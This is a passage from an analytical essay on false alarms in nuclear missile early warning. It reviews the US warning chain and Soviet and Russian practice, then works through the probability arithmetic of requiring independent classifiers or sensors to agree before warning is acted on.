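# Independent classifiers and two-confirmation rules against false alarms in nuclear early warning

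## How missile warning works and what is proposed

Nuclear early warning is the detection of a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight, so that a government can protect its forces and decide whether to retaliate. The United States, Russia and China run satellites and radars for this purpose. Such a system can raise a false alarm (a false positive), reporting an attack when there is none, or miss an attack (a false negative), reporting it too late to be useful or not at all. One proposed safeguard against false alarms is to have several separately built programs judge the sensor data without communicating with each other, and to allow no action until they agree. Whether that would help depends a good deal on where in the warning process the programs make their judgements and what people do with them.

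Most of what outsiders know about the warning chain comes from the United States. The fullest official account is SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction issued in 2011 by US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces. Strategic Command released it with redactions in 2018, after the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Hayes (2026), examines the text in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Hayes warns that Strategic Command may have since replaced the instruction and modernised the equipment, but considers the basic design as relevant now as it was in 2011.

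### From the launch to the President

A ballistic missile's motor gives off intense heat while it burns, and infrared sensors on satellites register it. For half a century the United States relied on the Defense Support Program, whose first satellite went up in 1970. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, as Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. The main satellites are now those of the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS, and Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, expects them to supply the first indication of any attack. (This is Peter L. Hays, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, not the Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute.)

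Radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed into their line of sight. The 2011 instruction lists early warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England. A newer one, the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, entered service for missile warning and tracking in December 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025).

Satellite data travel through relay stations to the Mission Control Station at Buckley in Colorado, where computers combine them into event reports. A second ground site can run in parallel, but only one site is "prime" at any moment. The other is a backup that keeps reports available if the prime site fails, and it does not verify the prime site's reports.

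From this point, people do most of the work. For North America, this is the job of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command. One group of NORAD staff correlates the reports, works out the characteristics of the supposed attack and makes a recommendation. The NORAD commander then validates the event and assesses whether the continent is under attack. If the responsible regional command cannot make an assessment, Strategic Command makes it.

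A series of conference calls follows. According to Hays, the early conferences assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates the response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The calls link the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and each call follows a script. Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. He proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him and chooses among prepared options, and the command centre sends his choice to the forces in short encrypted messages. For a missile fired from another continent, all of this must happen within 15 to 30 minutes.

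### Detection, discrimination, notification

SI 534-16 divides the warning task into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a "mission event", such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and from background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means separating events that threaten US interests from those that do not, using characteristics such as location and direction of flight. Notification means sending the results to command centres by computer or by voice.

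Strategic Command wrote that in all three roles, how well the system performs is related to how often it produces anomalous reports. Operators can adjust that relationship, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". In detection, for example, a lower threshold catches fainter missiles but lets in more glare, and a higher one does the reverse. No threshold can prevent both missed missiles and false alarms as long as some glare resembles some missiles.

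The US military has settled on two different compromises. Commanders in a theatre of war, who face short-range missiles and have very little time, adopted a policy of "assured" warning, which provides the fastest possible reports but accepts more false ones. Strategic warning, the kind that reaches the President, has "little room for error" and must be unambiguous. Both kinds of warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, and Hayes points out that a fault in the shared parts could affect both. He is also sceptical of the word "unambiguous", which recurs throughout the instruction. Real information usually arrives degraded, and he thinks that designs based on any other assumption are often misleading, "if not delusional".

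The theatre procedures also define two errors. A "false report" is a released report of a missile event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release. These definitions concern missiles, whereas false alarms and missed attacks, as defined above, concern attacks. If satellites correctly detect a research rocket, for example, that is not a false report in Strategic Command's sense, but it becomes a false alarm if discrimination fails and somebody reports the rocket as an attack. If the software marks a patch of solar glare as a possible missile and an operator dismisses it, no false alarm occurs.

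### Why launch under attack raises the stakes

Launch under attack is the option to fire missiles after warning but before the incoming warheads land. Hays instead calls this option "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a response that waits for the first detonations. His third category, "ride out", means waiting until the first strike is over.

A false alarm is far more dangerous when a government may launch before impact than when it intends to ride out an attack. A government that waits will learn that the alarm was false when nothing explodes, before anyone retaliates. The alarm may still do harm, since forces that go on alert can frighten the other side. A government that launches before impact must rely on its sensors, its software and the people who interpret them, and it cannot recall a ballistic missile after discovering the error.

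The United States has not made public how heavily it relies on launch on warning. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, states without qualification that it has a launch-on-warning policy, which may leave less than 20 minutes to decide. Hays gives a more careful account, in which US plans contain elements of all three responses and Washington deliberately keeps adversaries guessing. The argument here requires only that the option exists. China seems to be acquiring it too. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a Pentagon assessment of December 2025 that Chinese radars and infrared satellites serve to enable a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike can detonate.

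### What the software does now

A classifier is a program that takes sensor data and returns a verdict, here "attack" or "no attack". It may be rule-based, with conditions for each verdict written by people, or trained, with conditions derived from past examples. Most programs in use today are rule-based. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based software that identifies a missile's launch and trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. The rules include preset thresholds. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a large enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory makes the system generate an alert automatically. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described semi-automated systems that depend on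 people to interpret incoming data. These programs therefore classify missiles and threats, while an officer judges whether they amount to an attack.

Trained classifiers are coming into use at the bottom of the chain, where the volume of data is greatest. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force account, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false ones for every real one. These figures imply only about five real events a month, whereas Hayes quotes a figure of six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two counts probably measure different things. The ratio is best read as a rough sign of how much operators have to dismiss. The Space Force calls the false events "false alarms", but in this report they are false tracks, meaning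 sensor returns that look for a while like a moving missile.

The project that Sodders describes, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, is meant to reduce the number of false tracks with software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. The software learns from archived real and false tracks, using features such as speed, shape and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. On its *Ground Systems* page, Northrop Grumman puts the reduction at 70 per cent. At the Space Force's ratio, the operator would still face 240 false tracks for every real one after an 80 per cent cut, or 360 after a 70 per cent cut.

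The clean record on real events is the more important result, and its weight depends on a number that the Space Force did not give, namely how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the mix matched the daily stream, there were only about 83. A filter that wrongly discarded 3.5 per cent of real missiles would still get through 83 of them without an error about one time in twenty. (The calculation is illustrative, and the study may well have included many more real tracks.)

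It is also unclear whether the software hides a track it rates as doubtful or shows it to the operator with a warning label. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators have to look at. But a Northrop Grumman director told C4ISRNET, a defence trade outlet, in January 2024 that the system would present a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. A program that hides tracks could cause a missed attack by itself, while one that only labels them could do so only if an operator accepted a wrong label. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but there is no known public confirmation that it did.

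Higher up the chain, the plans are for software that merges data. NORAD already has a tool called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture, according to Mishra and Reiner. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit solicited a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, an AI system that would fuse satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence into alerts with a confidence score, within five seconds of the data arriving and preferably within two. The alerts would support analysts or, where the user wants it, "automated workflows". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) discusses the plan in the context of missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The solicitation covers space and missile threats in general, not nuclear attack warning specifically,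 though much of the data would be of the same kind.

China is moving in a similar direction, though the evidence for this is thinner. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists radars and early warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI for situational awareness and decision making. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argued in June 2025 that China's progress toward launch on warning gives it more reason to let AI process the warning data.

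### The proposal

Against this background the proposed safeguard has three conditions.

1. Several classifiers, at least two, each return a verdict of "attack" or "no attack". Separate teams build them, with separate code and, for trained classifiers, separate training data.
2. The classifiers do not communicate. None receives another's verdict, or any intermediate result, before it returns its own.
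3. A stated action may go ahead only if enough of the classifiers return "attack". With *n* classifiers the rule names a number *k*, and at least *k* of the *n* must agree. For a pair the strictest version is two-out-of-two, which gives each classifier a veto.

In this scheme, agreement is required for the next step but does not automatically trigger it. The scheme is therefore compatible with the 2025 promise by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use.

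The three conditions do not specify the "stated action", which could be waking the President, convening a missile attack conference or releasing a launch order. A rule that is tolerable for releasing a launch order could be much too slow for waking the President. The conditions also do not specify what data the classifiers use. Both programs could read the same infrared data, or one could read infrared and the other radar. If both read the same infrared data, a strange reflection that reaches the satellite reaches both programs. The conditions also do not cover a classifier that crashes and returns nothing. Under a two-out-of-two rule, treating a missing result as "no attack" would let one broken computer block a true warning.

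Parts of the proposal have appeared in print. Higgins, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, suggested using "multiple AI algorithms trained on different sets of data" to protect against bad data, and said decision-makers should always be able to check an AI's conclusions against other independent sources. This covers much of the first condition, but it is one sentence in a short article, and Higgins does not mention keeping the algorithms isolated or requiring them to agree.

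Richter and Tom, in an article the Jamestown Foundation published in April 2026, come closer to the structure but do not recommend it. They ask whether China requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm a launch, as the United States does under the name "dual phenomenology". Beijing does not say, so they list signs that an outsider might look for, such as "dual algorithms", meaning separate assessments that each draw on one type of sensor. They find few such signs. The Chinese research they survey favours speed and a single verdict from fused data, and they conclude that China is probably not prioritising a robust two-sensor requirement. They do not claim high confidence, because the subject is so secret.

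No state is publicly known to run several isolated classifiers and require them to agree before it acts, though a classified arrangement could exist. The closest known practice is the American two-sensor rule, which concerns sources of evidence and doesn't have independently built programs vote on that evidence. The Space Force has announced plans to centralise processing in FORGE, its new ground system for missile warning. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders quotes an officer who complains that data used to sit in separate "stovepipes"; under FORGE, a central system will process all of it. Space Operations Command accepted the second instalment of FORGE at Buckley in September 2025, and the Space Force expects the system to support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock missile warning by early 2027. FORGE is later to take in data from the early warning radars as well, so infrared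 and radar evidence would pass through the same software.

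## What counts as a second confirmation

A two-confirmation rule permits a stated action only after two separate sources have returned an "attack" verdict. The rule must specify what the two sources are, what they must agree on, and which action their agreement permits. Dual phenomenology, the American practice of checking infrared satellite data against radar data, specifies the two sources but leaves most of the rest to officers' judgement.

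### What the sources agree on, and what follows

Two sources that agree only that a missile has been launched have often not agreed on enough to confirm an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them produced an unusual "threat fan", roughly the area where a missile could come down. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the launch led to a conference of senior US officers. Because the missiles were real, a satellite and a radar that both confirmed a launch would have been correct. To distinguish the exercise from an attack, the two would also have had to agree on the target.

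Agreement on the target is harder to get, because only the radar tracks the missile late enough for its path to show where it will land. If officers rely on the satellite for the launch and the radar for the target, they have used two sensors, but each part of their conclusion depends on only one. The only check on a radar error about the target is the satellite's rougher estimate of the heading.

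What counts as a second confirmation also depends on the size of the attack. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Soviet alarms distinguished "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect a single missile. With such a system, a rule that required agreement on every missile would often block a true report, but a rule that only required agreement that a launch was massive might work. That rule would still need to tolerate different counts, since a satellite that counts 200 missiles and a radar that counts 150 agree for most purposes.

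Both reports must also be about the same missiles. If a satellite reports a launch in Siberia and a radar reports an object over the Pacific, neither confirms the other. A wide margin for matching times and positions lets unrelated errors count as agreement, while a narrow one can reject two slightly inaccurate reports of the same missile.

The American system of 1980 had three steps, which permitted different actions. A satellite detection alone could lead to a missile display conference among duty officers. In 1979 they held 78 of these to evaluate possible threats to North America, as well as 1,544 routine ones. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and could order first steps to protect the forces; Hart and Goldwater counted four in 1979 and 1980. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but none had ever taken place.

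Hart and Goldwater describe dual phenomenology as "an important cross-check for evaluating ambiguous data". Neither they nor Hayes, in his analysis of SI 534-16, reports a rule that bars the President from acting until both infrared and radar have confirmed an attack. Such a rule may exist in secret, but on the public record, American dual phenomenology informs human judgement without formally restricting it.

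The senators' report does describe something close to a two-confirmation rule for a much smaller action. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, used to alert bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. After two false alarms in June 1980, the command told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare the data directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD. A quick check makes sense here because such an alert is easy to call off and the bombers have only minutes to escape a real attack.

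### Two physical signals

Infrared sensors and radars go wrong for different physical reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a missile's exhaust but returns no radar echo, and a spent rocket stage falling out of orbit returns an echo but has no burning motor. Requiring both signals therefore catches most errors that come from the physics of one sensor. It does not catch a harmless rocket mistaken for an attack, because that rocket also has a hot exhaust and a solid body. It also does not catch faults in equipment that handles both signals, such as shared software.

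When the US Air Force planned its infrared satellites in the 1960s, it valued them partly as a countercheck on the older radars, to guard against both surprise attack and false alarms, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*. Radar confirmation also takes time to arrive, and until it does the satellites are the only source. Hart and Goldwater expected coastal radars to pick up submarine missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars to pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that.

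SI 534-16 includes a measure of how much double coverage is available. The manager of each sensor system rates the system by the share of a defined "threat area" it covers: red for less than 25 per cent, yellow for 25 to 74.9 per cent and green for 75 per cent or more. Strategic Command uses the infrared and radar ratings to derive its "warning coverage", the capability to detect launches by both phenomena.

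Infrared and radar may overlap on only half of the area even when both are rated green, because each can miss a different quarter. If both are rated yellow, they may not overlap at all. Hayes does not report how Strategic Command combines the ratings, or what ratings the real sensors received.

### Two sensors of one kind

Two infrared satellites that view the same missile from different angles provide stereo coverage. In SI 534-16, stereo coverage is part of theatre warning, the faster and less exacting system for commanders in the field. Commanders rate an area of interest as green only if it has 100 per cent stereo coverage, but Hayes does not describe this as a condition for releasing a report.

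The usual reason for stereo coverage is that two lines of sight fix a missile's position in three dimensions. Geoffrey Forden, an analyst at MIT, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008) that removing false alarms may be a more important reason. The brightest reflections occur when the sun, a cloud and a satellite nearly line up, and a second satellite elsewhere is not on that line. The Soviet Union put early warning satellites into two very different kinds of orbit, and Forden, Podvig and Postol suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that it may have done so partly for this reason.

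A second satellite catches errors caused by the viewing angle or by a malfunction in one spacecraft. It does not help with a source that looks hot from every direction, such as a large fire or a research rocket. It also repeats any error caused by a design flaw the two satellites share.

If the ground software reports an explosion only when several sensors of one kind register it, it will report fewer real explosions than if any one sensor were enough. In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, who taught at the US National Defense University, write that people who work on nuclear-detonation sensors call this "the silent sensor syndrome". To make up for the missed explosions, the government must buy more sensors. Nuño and Standley suspect that companies which both supply the sensors and do the systems engineering have an interest in those extra purchases.

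### Two programs reading the same data

In 1980 the satellites and the coastal Pave Paws radars sent their data on submarine missiles directly to four command posts. NORAD, which ran one of them, also sent its own analysis to the other three, so that duty officers there had "two separate computations" to compare. They could not make this comparison for the northern radars, whose data reached them only through NORAD.

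Comparing two computations catches faults that arise after the data split into two streams. A fault of this kind caused the June 1980 alarms, when a bad chip in NORAD's communications equipment inserted false reports of missiles into its messages while the displays fed directly by the sensors showed none. The comparison does not catch problems already in the data before the split, such as a misleading reflection.

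A second program can do more than a second copy of the first, since it may interpret the same reflection differently. In a similar case in the Soviet Union in September 1983, people provided the second interpretation. A computer had classified signals from a warning satellite as missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, and his crew found no fault in the equipment, but they could not confirm a launch when they checked the satellite's visual picture. According to Podvig, this was one of several reasons why Petrov reported the alarm as false; he also doubted that the United States would attack with so few missiles. The crew's check helped because it used the data differently from the computer. Two programs that relied on the same features of the signal could easily both have raised the alarm, even if separate teams had written them.

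### Two looks by one system

The early American warning satellites rotated six times a minute, so their telescopes saw each point every ten seconds. Forden guessed in 2008 that the newer ones took an image at least once a second. Repeated looks catch brief errors, such as a burst of electronic noise. They also make it harder to mistake a natural event for a missile, because the event would have to match the missile's whole path.

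Repeated looks by the same sensor let through any false signal that persists. Forden, in Arms Control Wonk, imagines a storm front crossing the edge of the visible Earth while the sun lights up one thundercloud after another, so that the bright spot seems to travel. He advises against relying too much on repetition. The 1983 alarm supports this advice. The computer first reported one launch and a few minutes later several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The lighting had not changed enough between looks to expose the mistake.

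A simpler confusion is to count one report twice, which could make a single mistake look like two reports in agreement. The American system sends messages over both a fast line and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so software at the receiving end deletes the later copy. Under SI 534-16, a theatre unit that reports one missile under two track numbers has also made an error, called a "double release".

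### Two human actions

SI 534-16 requires a "two action release" in peacetime. An operator in the theatre warning system must take "two separate actions to release a missile event message", for example by entering the release command twice. Despite its name, this requirement has little to do with a confirmation rule. A site commander may drop the second action in a crisis.

The procedure can catch a slip of the hand, but it cannot catch a mistaken belief, because the same person takes both actions for the same reason while looking at the same screen. Hayes warns against confusing it with the two-person rule, which requires two people to act together. A second person can stop a colleague who is confused or disloyal, but two people looking at the same false display still have only one source of information.

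### Russian practice

The Soviet Union chose a very different second source, nuclear explosions on its own territory. In Podvig's reconstruction, an alarm from the satellites or radars could lead at most to a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. Issuing the preliminary command probably required a conference call among the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. The leadership could then order retaliation only after the General Staff had confirmed the attack, typically by detecting nuclear explosions. Podvig's account relies largely on interviews and books by insiders, since few official documents are available.

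The Soviet rule thus allowed preparation based on early warning but required a second, physically different source for the launch itself. The preparation was significant because the preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

Geography made the American approach less attractive to the Soviet Union, which had no radars stationed far forward. By the time a radar could confirm a satellite's report, little time remained for a decision. Podvig writes that satellites could supply an independent confirmation but could not lengthen that time.

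It is unclear whether Russia still waits for explosions. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles". The 2024 version added the massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means". Podvig reads this as a clear indication that Russia could launch on warning alone. But he suspects the wording may serve mainly to keep an attacker guessing, and he thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed. Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw no reason to believe that current strategies had discarded launch on warning. The quoted doctrine passages do not state whether data from a single source can be "reliable" enough.

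The trade publication Army Recognition describes a sequence that resembles dual phenomenology. After satellite data are verified, a command post announces a launch. Radars then track the target from 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres away, and if it is flying towards Russia, an alert goes to the political and military leadership. The description gives the order in which information arrives, but does not establish that the leadership would refuse to act on one source alone.

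It is also unclear how many of the satellites still work. According to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025), Podvig concluded in December 2025 that only one appeared to be operational, below the minimum of four. In January 2026 he wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet". His project's reference page, *Early warning*, lists four that may be working and says reliable detection would probably take ten. If the lower count is right, Russia must rely on radar alone for part of each day.

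### Hard cases

A radar may search a patch of sky because a satellite has reported a launch there. A U.S. Space Force document on the service's organisation describes a unit that operates both satellite and ground-based warning sensors and also supplies "tipping and cueing" to missile defence forces. A reflection from a cloud could not produce a radar echo, so a cued echo is still evidence of a solid object. But the radar's result is no longer fully independent of the satellite's. If operators accept a weaker echo because they expect a missile, a false satellite report makes a false radar detection more likely. If the satellite gives the wrong position, the radar may search the wrong patch and miss a real missile. A cued echo can reasonably count as a second confirmation if it passes the same threshold as an uncued one. It would not count under the proposal's ban on communication, because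 the cue is itself a message.

A classifier trained on another classifier's verdicts has a much weaker claim to count as a second confirmation. Suppose program A has sorted an archive of tracks into missiles and non-missiles, and a different team trains program B to reproduce the sorting. If A mistakes a certain kind of reflection for a missile, B learns to do the same. Their later agreement shows mainly that B learned to copy A. Isolating the two programs while they run does not help, because B already learned the error in training. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns more generally that errors from a flawed model could spread through connected military systems. Here the connection is easy to overlook because it lies in the training data. Analysts can also pass A's errors to B if they look at A's verdicts before labeling the archive. B would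 still be useful as a check against a crash or a broken processor in A.

Some missiles are detectable by only one kind of sensor, at least until very late. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a weapon that put a warhead into a partial orbit, from which it could approach the United States over the South Pole. Even on an eastward or westward course, according to The Space Review, radar might not have detected it until five minutes before impact. A rule that strictly required both infrared and radar confirmation would have blocked a true warning for most of the flight. The rule could instead count a sensor without coverage as giving no result and rely on the other sensor alone. That avoids missing the attack, but it removes the protection against false alarms on the routes an attacker would prefer.

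A second sensor's failure to detect an attack must be interpreted with the same care. Hendrickx notes in *EKS* that Soviet commanders may well have called off the 1983 alarm because no radar confirmed it. But the lack of radar confirmation could have shown that the alarm was false only once the supposed missiles should have risen into the radars' view. In 1995, when Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine missile, satellites showed no launches from the missile fields in the United States. This was good evidence against an attack from those fields, but Forden and colleagues point out that it could not rule out further submarine missiles, because Russia lacked reliable coverage of the Atlantic and the Pacific.

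A report of a nuclear detonation is the strongest second confirmation and the last to arrive. Nuño and Standley describe infrared and detonation sensors as two independent sources that use different physical principles. A nuclear flash at the end of an infrared track shows that the missile was real and carried a nuclear weapon. Detonation sensors have an extremely low, but not zero, rate of false alarms. Their confirmation comes too late for a launch before the first impact, but it can support launch under attack in the Soviet sense, which means launching after the first warheads have landed and while others are still on their way.

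Infrared missile warning and detonation detection rely on different physics, but they are not fully separate sources. The early American warning satellites carried both an infrared telescope and a detonation sensor, although GPS satellites now carry detonation sensors too. Instructions from the U.S. Space Force (2022) assign missile warning and detonation detection to the same units. SI 534-16 does, however, require officers to assess every detonation report separately, whatever they concluded about earlier missiles or explosions.

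A detonation can also be real without confirming a missile attack. In November 2026, German public media, citing intelligence sources, reported that Russia might put a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit by the end of the year (Höller, 2026, *Russia may launch nuke-laden satellite by year's end, German report warns*). If such a weapon exploded in space while a warning satellite was reporting a false launch, two sensors would have raised alarms about different things. The explosion might still be the start of an attack, since high-altitude nuclear bursts can blind early warning radars. In that case, the explosion would also have disabled the sensors needed to check whether the attack was real.

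## How requiring agreement changes the odds

Requiring two systems to agree makes false alarms rarer and missed attacks more common. Both effects are simple to calculate if the systems are conditionally independent. This means that a false alarm from one system on a day without an attack doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and a miss by one during an attack doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Real systems often share parts, data or design habits that make them fail together, so assuming independence makes every agreement rule look better than it is. The calculations in this section rely on that assumption, and the next section drops it.

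### The arithmetic of agreement

Let *p* be the probability that a system raises a false alarm on a day without an attack, and *d* the probability that it detects an attack when there is one. If two independent systems with these probabilities must both signal an attack, the pair raises a false alarm with probability *p*² and detects an attack with probability *d*².

If an alarm from either system is enough to trigger a warning, the pair gives no warning only when neither system raises an alarm. The pair's false-alarm probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or nearly 2*p* when *p* is small, and its detection probability is 1 − (1 − *d*)².

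With three systems and a two-out-of-three rule, exactly two can raise a false alarm in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three do so with probability *p*³. The rule's false-alarm probability is therefore 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and its detection probability is 3*d*² − 2*d*³. For a general *k*-out-of-*n* rule, the probability of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities that exactly *k*, *k* + 1, and so on up to *n* systems raise one. Engineers use the same formulas for sensor networks. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) calls the either-of-two rule OR and the both-of-two rule AND.

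As an illustration, suppose that each system has a daily false-alarm probability of 0.001 and detects 99 per cent of attacks. (These are round numbers and don't describe any real system.)

| Rule | Daily false-alarm probability | Average time between false alarms | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.001 | 2.7 years | 99% |
| Either of two | 0.002 | 1.4 years | 99.99% |
| Both of two | 0.000001 | 2,700 years | 98.01% |
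| Two out of three | 0.000003 | 910 years | 99.97% |
| All three | 0.000000001 | 2.7 million years | 97.03% |

Requiring two systems to agree makes false alarms a thousand times rarer than with one system, but roughly doubles the share of missed attacks, from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent. A two-out-of-three rule produces three times as many false alarms as this two-system rule, but it misses only about one attack in 3,400. This is far fewer than a single system misses, because an attack goes undetected only if at least two systems miss it. For the same reason, one crashed classifier cannot block a true warning.

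Adding more classifiers reduces false alarms only if the number that must agree (*k*) rises with the total (*n*). Ten classifiers form 45 different pairs, so a rule that accepts any two alarms out of ten would produce about 45 times as many false alarms as a rule that uses only two classifiers and requires both to agree.

According to *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013), the best way to combine yes-or-no outputs from identical and conditionally independent sensors is a *k*-out-of-*n* rule, which signals an attack when at least *k* of the *n* sensors do. Each alarm is equally strong evidence, so only the number of alarms matters. The right *k* depends on how common attacks are and how harmful each kind of error is. If one system is much more reliable than the others, a plain count gives its output too little weight.

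Turner (1969) applied these rules to missile warning in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. He considered three hypothetical warning systems that each detected 95 per cent of attacks. Acting on a warning from any one system would catch 99.99 per cent of attacks, requiring two would catch 99.27 per cent, and requiring all three would catch only 85.74 per cent. Turner thought the two-out-of-three rule offered the best combination of detection, false warnings and speed, but cautioned that this depended on his many assumptions.

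### Why two agreeing alarms can still be a coin toss

The probability that an alarm is genuine depends on both these figures and the base rate, which is the probability of an attack before taking any alarm into account. Suppose the base rate is one in a million per day, or about one attack every 2,700 years.

Bayes' rule gives the updated probability and is easiest to apply to odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by *d*/*p*, which is 0.99/0.001, or 990. The odds start at about one to a million, and one alarm raises them to about one to a thousand, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, raising them to almost one to one, a probability of about 50 per cent.

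In 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and both systems would detect 98 of them. Both would also give a false alarm on the same day about 100 times. An officer who sees both alarms therefore cannot tell whether they signal one of the 98 attacks or one of the 100 false alarms. Each system errs on only one quiet day in a thousand, which is good by ordinary standards, but attacks are as rare as the pair's joint errors. A single system would do much worse, with 99 true alarms and 100,000 false ones.

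A system's silence is evidence against an attack. If one system of a pair raises an alarm and the other does not, the silence divides the odds of an attack by about 100, and the probability falls to about one in 100,000. The two-out-of-three rule ignores this evidence. It treats an alarm from all three systems, when the probability of an attack is 99.9 per cent, the same as an alarm from only two, when the probability is only about 1 per cent. An officer who knew only that the rule had been satisfied should put the probability at 25 per cent, so it would be better to show the officer each system's result.

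Nobody can measure the real base rate. The Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman attempts only an order-of-magnitude estimate for full-scale nuclear war, and considers 10 per cent a year "almost surely too high". Even at that rate, a single alarm from one of the example systems would be false about four times in five, though two agreeing alarms would be genuine 99.6 per cent of the time. The rate that matters for early warning is lower than Hellman's, because a nuclear war could also begin in ways other than a surprise missile attack. The case for distrusting a lone alarm is therefore fairly robust, but the value of a double alarm depends heavily on the base rate.

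The base rate presumably rises in a crisis, so it makes sense to take an alarm more seriously then, but it matters how this is done. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that the United States and Russia want alarms from both satellites and radar in calm periods but may accept one of the two in a crisis. In a supplement, Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two of them justified a "high-confidence assessment". Under this rule, strategic intelligence, which is evidence about the base rate, could take the place of a second sensor's confirmation.

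In the example, intelligence should count as a full vote only if it raises the odds of an attack about as much as a sensor alarm does. It would have to raise the daily probability a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. If the crisis raised it only to one in ten thousand, a single alarm would still be false 91 per cent of the time. Unlike a sensor's vote, a vote from intelligence can also last for weeks. US forces stayed on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis. If intelligence counts as one vote throughout a crisis, an alarm from either sensor is enough to satisfy a two-confirmation rule. Over 30 days, the chance that at least one of the two example sensors raises a false alarm is about 6 per cent, whereas the chance that both do so on the same day is 0.003 per cent.

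Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a much higher figure for a country that launches on warning. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as a false alarm. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) objected that earlier work by Sennott and Crissey had counted every missile display conference among duty officers. NORAD held 255 of these in 1983, but only six of the more serious threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983.

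### How often false alarms coincide by chance

The example above treats any two alarms on the same day as agreement, even if they are twelve hours apart. A real system would require the alarms to occur within minutes of each other, which makes chance agreement much rarer.

Suppose that two systems raise false alarms at steady rates of *r*₁ and *r*₂ a year, and that two alarms count as agreeing if they occur within a time *t* of each other, in either order. Around each alarm from the first system there is a window of length 2*t*, and on average 2 × *r*₂ × *t* alarms from the second system fall inside it. With *r*₁ such windows a year, the number of chance agreements a year is about

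2 × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *t*,

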